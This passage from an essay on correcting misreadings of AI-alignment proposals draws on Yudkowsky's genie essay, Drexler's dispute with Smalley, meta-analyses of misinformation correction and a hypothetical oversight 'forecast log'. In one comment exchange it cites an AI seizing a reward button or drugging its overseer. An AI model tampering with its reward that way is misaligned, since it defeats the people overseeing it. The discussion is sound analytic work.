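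The preface doesn't name anyone who had misrepresented the essay. Barnett couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant him. He had already denied holding this reading in his own post, and he denied it again in the comments. He added that if people had a reliable, readable function for rating outcomes, developers could point to that function and would only have to get an AI to care about it, instead of about something as complicated as human values.

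Yudkowsky answered that such a function might help with some approaches, but would not reduce the complexity of what has to end up inside the AI. The function would also have to exist somewhere in the physical world. If it were a person pressing a button, the AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button.

Another commenter explained this side of the argument with an analogy from biology. A scientist wants to grow meat from cow cells and needs a cell with about 500 particular genetic variants. A colleague gives her a computer program that scores genomes, so she now knows exactly what she wants, but the cells in her laboratory still don't have the variants and she has no way to add them.

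Barnett could accept all this, because his claim was only about specifying what people want, not about getting an AI to want it. He called the specification problem outer alignment, and Yudkowsky objected that somebody else had invented that term years after the essay. A third person then pointed out that Barnett was disputing a larger argument to which the essay contributed, not the essay's own point, and Barnett confirmed this. The preface mentions that larger argument.

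Nobody in this exchange defended the reading that Yudkowsky had rejected. The preface may have contributed to this, but Barnett, at least, had rejected that reading before the preface. We can't tell from the comments whether the preface corrected people elsewhere who did believe the misreading.

The preface also drew two objections that a narrower one might have avoided. One commenter agreed that people had misread the essay but disputed the claim that it wasn't about AI, since its genies plainly stand for powerful AI systems. Another argued that the complexity of human values and the difficulty of learning to predict them are much the same thing, so the essay couldn't be about only one of them. Yudkowsky needed only to say that he had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and to explain what the essay does argue.

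One participant thought Yudkowsky had heard the same poor arguments so often that he was too quick to treat new ones as the same, though the participant also admitted taking a while to understand Barnett. The suggested remedy was a paraphrase test in which the author restates the critic's argument, beginning the reply with "I think you're saying X" and ending it by asking whether it had missed the point. Yudkowsky complained that whichever argument he answered, somebody would tell him it wasn't the real one. He wished people could pay to bid up the arguments they most wanted him to address.

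A smaller misreading in the same comments was easy to correct. Someone defended the essay by saying that its genie was trying to subvert the user's wishes. Another commenter replied that the genie is a pump that only reruns time until it gets the outcome, without malice. The first commenter reread the essay and agreed. The mistake was about what a fictional machine does, so anyone could check it against the text, and nobody's reputation depended on the answer.

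### A rebuttal in the same issue

Yudkowsky's preface came many years late, but Drexler's experience with molecular manufacturing suggests that an immediate rebuttal can fail too. Drexler proposed that tiny machines could guide chemical reactions by constraining how molecules move, much as enzymes do in cells. In the popular version, robots with fingers picked up single atoms and stacked them. Chemists rightly called this absurd, because atoms that form strong bonds can't simply be picked up and put down.

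In 2001 *Scientific American* published an article by Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, that attacked the idea of such robots. According to *When Ideas Round to False*, Drexler had an article on the two pages before it, in which he pointed out that Smalley's description misrepresented his ideas. Drexler writes that the robot version still became overwhelmingly dominant, and he thinks the Nobel Prize gave Smalley's side an advantage.

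This is Drexler's side of his dispute with Smalley. He does cite an outside assessment, a 2006 review by a committee of the US National Academies. In the passages he quotes, the committee found that his technical arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge" and compared his work to early theoretical studies of rockets for spaceflight. It also described the devices as "as-yet unrealizable". The review supports his claim that there was a serious proposal to misread, but it doesn't establish that Smalley misread it, since a chemist could have understood the proposal and still doubted that anyone would ever build the machines.

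Drexler also says that a culture war surrounded the start of the US government's nanotechnology programme and hardened the rejection of his ideas. If so, some people rejected molecular manufacturing for reasons that no explanation of the chemistry would have changed.

The criticism also changed as it spread. Chemists said that robots couldn't stack atoms, and Drexler writes that people came to remember this as a claim that no tiny machine can build anything with atomic precision. Molecular machinery in living cells already builds things that way. An author in this position has to clarify the objection as well as the proposal, preferably by agreeing with the part that is right. Drexler could agree that robotic fingers can't stack atoms, then explain why his machines would need neither fingers nor loose atoms.

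### How well do corrections work?

Nobody knows what readers of GSAI or Drexler would have believed without the clarifications. Psychologists can make that comparison by giving some people a false claim and others the same claim followed by a correction. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 such tests and found that corrections had a moderate average effect on belief (r = .35). The effect was much smaller for real-world misinformation (r = .14) than for claims invented for the experiment (r = .48). An author correcting a real critic would probably see an effect closer to the smaller figure.

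Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, measured how much a false claim still influences people after it is corrected. Across 32 studies with 6,527 people, a small influence remained on average (r = −.05, p = .045). Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the false claim. They worked less well when people had heard the claim several times, when its source was credible, or when the correction came after a delay.

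Smalley was a credible source, and by Drexler's account his readers had come across the idea of the robots many times before, which helps explain how a prompt rebuttal could fail. The result about sources also suggests that the critic who spread a misreading is the best person to correct it.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín seemed more discouraging. They wrote in the abstract that "attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were, on average, not successful". After they fixed some coding mistakes, the average effect was d = 0.11, which isn't statistically different from zero. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) argues that this result came from pooling two different kinds of effect.

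Suppose a forecast log records readers' ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely it is that the agent learns from the verdicts. Their average is 30 before they see a critic's post, 70 after they see it, and 50 after they read the author's clarification. The clarification has then reversed half of the increase that followed the post.

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: how far belief fell after the clarification | 70 − 50 | +20 |
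| Persistence: how far belief remains above its starting point, counted as negative | −(50 − 30) | −20 |
| Average of the two | (20 − 20) ÷ 2 | 0 |

The clarification undid half of the damage, but averaging the half undone with the half that remains, which has the opposite sign, gives zero. The psychologist Joe Simmons compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five still to lose would wrongly suggest that the diet had failed. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) separated the two kinds of effect in the corrected data and found an average of 0.48 for correction (damage undone) and −0.39 for persistence (damage remaining).

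Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the pooling in a reply to Butler and colleagues. They had wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a false belief, and on their measure a zero means that as much of the belief persisted as the correction removed. Only 28% of the experiments had measured both correction and persistence, so pooling let them use the rest. They also suspected that researchers who study correction leave ineffective corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence leave out cases where little persisted. Combining the two kinds of study made the results look less biased. They did not dispute that corrections have an effect, which they put at d = 0.39, close to the average benefit of refutation texts.

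Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "successful" means. A correction that removes half of a false belief has worked by Butler and colleagues' definition, but by Chan and Albarracín's it has only matched the misinformation. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis and confirmed its main results, but this doesn't settle which definition is better. The correction effect is the more useful figure for an author deciding whether to publish a clarification, while persistence matters for deciding whether one clarification will be enough.

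The two sides also disagreed about how many people had misunderstood the 2023 paper. Butler and colleagues checked 52 papers that cited it and counted 18 that used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín counted only six of the same 52. They discounted some of the others because those papers referred to the "debunking effect", which was Chan and Albarracín's name for their pooled measure. But most people would take "debunking was not successful" to mean that corrections don't work, just as they take "guaranteed" to mean certain.

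Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the underlying studies differ so much. Still, the averages all suggest that a correction is worth making but will probably leave some of the mistake in place.

### Filling the gap

A correction may leave a mistake in place because it removes an explanation without supplying another. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message suggested a cause, and a later one withdrew it. Students who read the correction right after the mistake drew as many conclusions from the withdrawn cause as those who read the correction later. The earlier theory was that a late correction fails because people have already built other beliefs on the mistake, but in that case the immediate correction should have worked better.

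One explanation is that the students still wanted to know why the warehouse had burned down. *Debunking health myths on the internet* describes the unpleasant gap that a correction can leave in someone's understanding of events, and suggests that people often prefer a complete but false account to an incomplete one. If the correction adds that police found evidence of arson, readers have a new cause and no longer need the old one. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, corrections that supply an alternative explanation work better than those that only withdraw the claim, and detailed corrections seem to work better than short ones.

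The finding about immediate corrections seems to conflict with Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that delay weakens corrections, but the fire experiment took place within one reading of a short story. In a public dispute, a delay of several weeks also gives people time to repeat the misreading to one another. An author should therefore reply promptly, but can safely take a day to get the explanation right.

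For the forecast log, the obvious clarification is "The agent does not learn from the overseers' verdicts." A reader who believed that it did now has no idea why the company collects verdicts at all, and RLHF is still the only explanation they know. A better version gives them another:

"The overseers' verdicts train only the forecasting model, though some readers thought that the agent learns from them. The model's forecasts give the company an early warning. When they are unusually low, staff suspend the agent's permission to take irreversible actions."

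This resembles a refutation text, but the last two sentences also explain what the verdicts are for, so the reader no longer needs RLHF to make sense of them.

The wording of a clarification may matter less than its content. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, varied the format of corrections in four experiments and found that it made little difference. A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites evidence that rude corrections work as well as neutral ones. That evidence is about beliefs, however, and an author who is rude to a critic may still lose the critic's help in correcting the record.

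*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that withdrawn information often keeps influencing people's reasoning even when they remember the withdrawal well. A detailed warning about this effect beforehand reduced it but did not eliminate it.

The author can test a clarification by showing a new reader the critic's post, then the clarification, and asking what the agent will do after overseers reject fifty deletions. A reader who saw only the clarification wouldn't have picked up the misreading, so their answer wouldn't show whether the clarification can correct it.

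### Who sees the clarification?

Even a very good clarification does nothing for people who never see it. In 2011 Banobi, Branch and Hilborn published a study of seven well-known papers on fisheries that other scientists had rebutted. As F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* reports, other papers had cited the seven originals 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals only 323 times. That is about 426 citations for each original and 13 for each rebuttal. Even if every citation of a rebuttal appeared beside a citation of the original it answered, at most

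323 ÷ 2,982 ≈ 11%

of the citations of the originals would have come with a rebuttal.

Seven papers from one field are a small sample, and all of them had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On* (2011), so few rebuttals could match their prominence. Some scientists may have read a rebuttal and not cited it. But an alignment proposal's author faces a similar problem whenever a famous critic's post has many more readers than the reply.

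However well written, a clarification can only correct the readers who see it. Suppose 1,000 people mistake the forecast log for RLHF after reading a critic's post, and 10% of them see the author's clarification. If it convinces half of them, 950 people still believe the mistake. If it convinced everyone who saw it, 900 still would. The author could achieve the same result by getting the original clarification to twice as many people.

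Different forms of clarification reach different people:

| Form | Who is likely to see it | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate post | People who follow the debate, including other critics | People who read only the proposal or only the criticism |
| Note at the top of the proposal | Everyone who opens the proposal from then on | People who have already read it, or who know it only from others |
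| Rewritten proposal | New readers, including those who skip notes | The same people, who may not know that anything has changed |
| Direct reply to the critic | The critic, and people who read the replies | People who read the criticism and stop there |

Ammann's separate post quoted the critiques it answered and invited corrections, and one of the main critics argued back. It was also long enough to address many objections. But the people most likely to read a long post about the critics of GSAI already know there is a dispute. Someone who saw only Dickson's sentence about 0% wouldn't know there was anything to look up.

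Yudkowsky's note comes before the story, so new readers see it before they can form the wrong impression. It can't reach people who had already read the essay in the previous seventeen years. More than a hundred other posts and comments had linked to the essay by then, and the note doesn't change how they describe it.

Rewriting the proposal removes the misleading sentence, so new readers don't have to keep track of both a mistake and its correction. But older criticism may then seem to attack something the author never wrote. The person who defended Barnett under Yudkowsky's essay had to add that Barnett's post had changed over time and that the defence applied only to the current version. Authors can avoid this by dating each change and quoting the old wording in a note at the end.

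Only a direct reply puts the correction next to the criticism, but the website may not allow a long one. Omohundro wanted to answer the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* where people would watch it, but YouTube and LinkedIn wouldn't accept a comment longer than a paragraph. He posted his long answer under Ammann's post instead, where people who had only watched the talk were unlikely to find it. A one-paragraph version with a link to the full answer would have fitted under the video.

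A direct reply is most useful when it leads the critic to correct the text that spread the misreading. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are more successful when they come from the source of the mistake. Critics are more likely to agree if the request is small and leaves their other objections alone. The forecast log's author could write, "Your point about overseers missing slow harms is right, and I've added it to the proposal. Would you be willing to add a line saying that the agent isn't trained on the verdicts?"

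If the critic refuses, the author can still post the short explanation as a reply and put it at the top of the proposal. If several critics have independently made the same mistake, something in the proposal probably caused it. A separate post is then worth the extra work, and the author will also need to rewrite the sentence that misled them.
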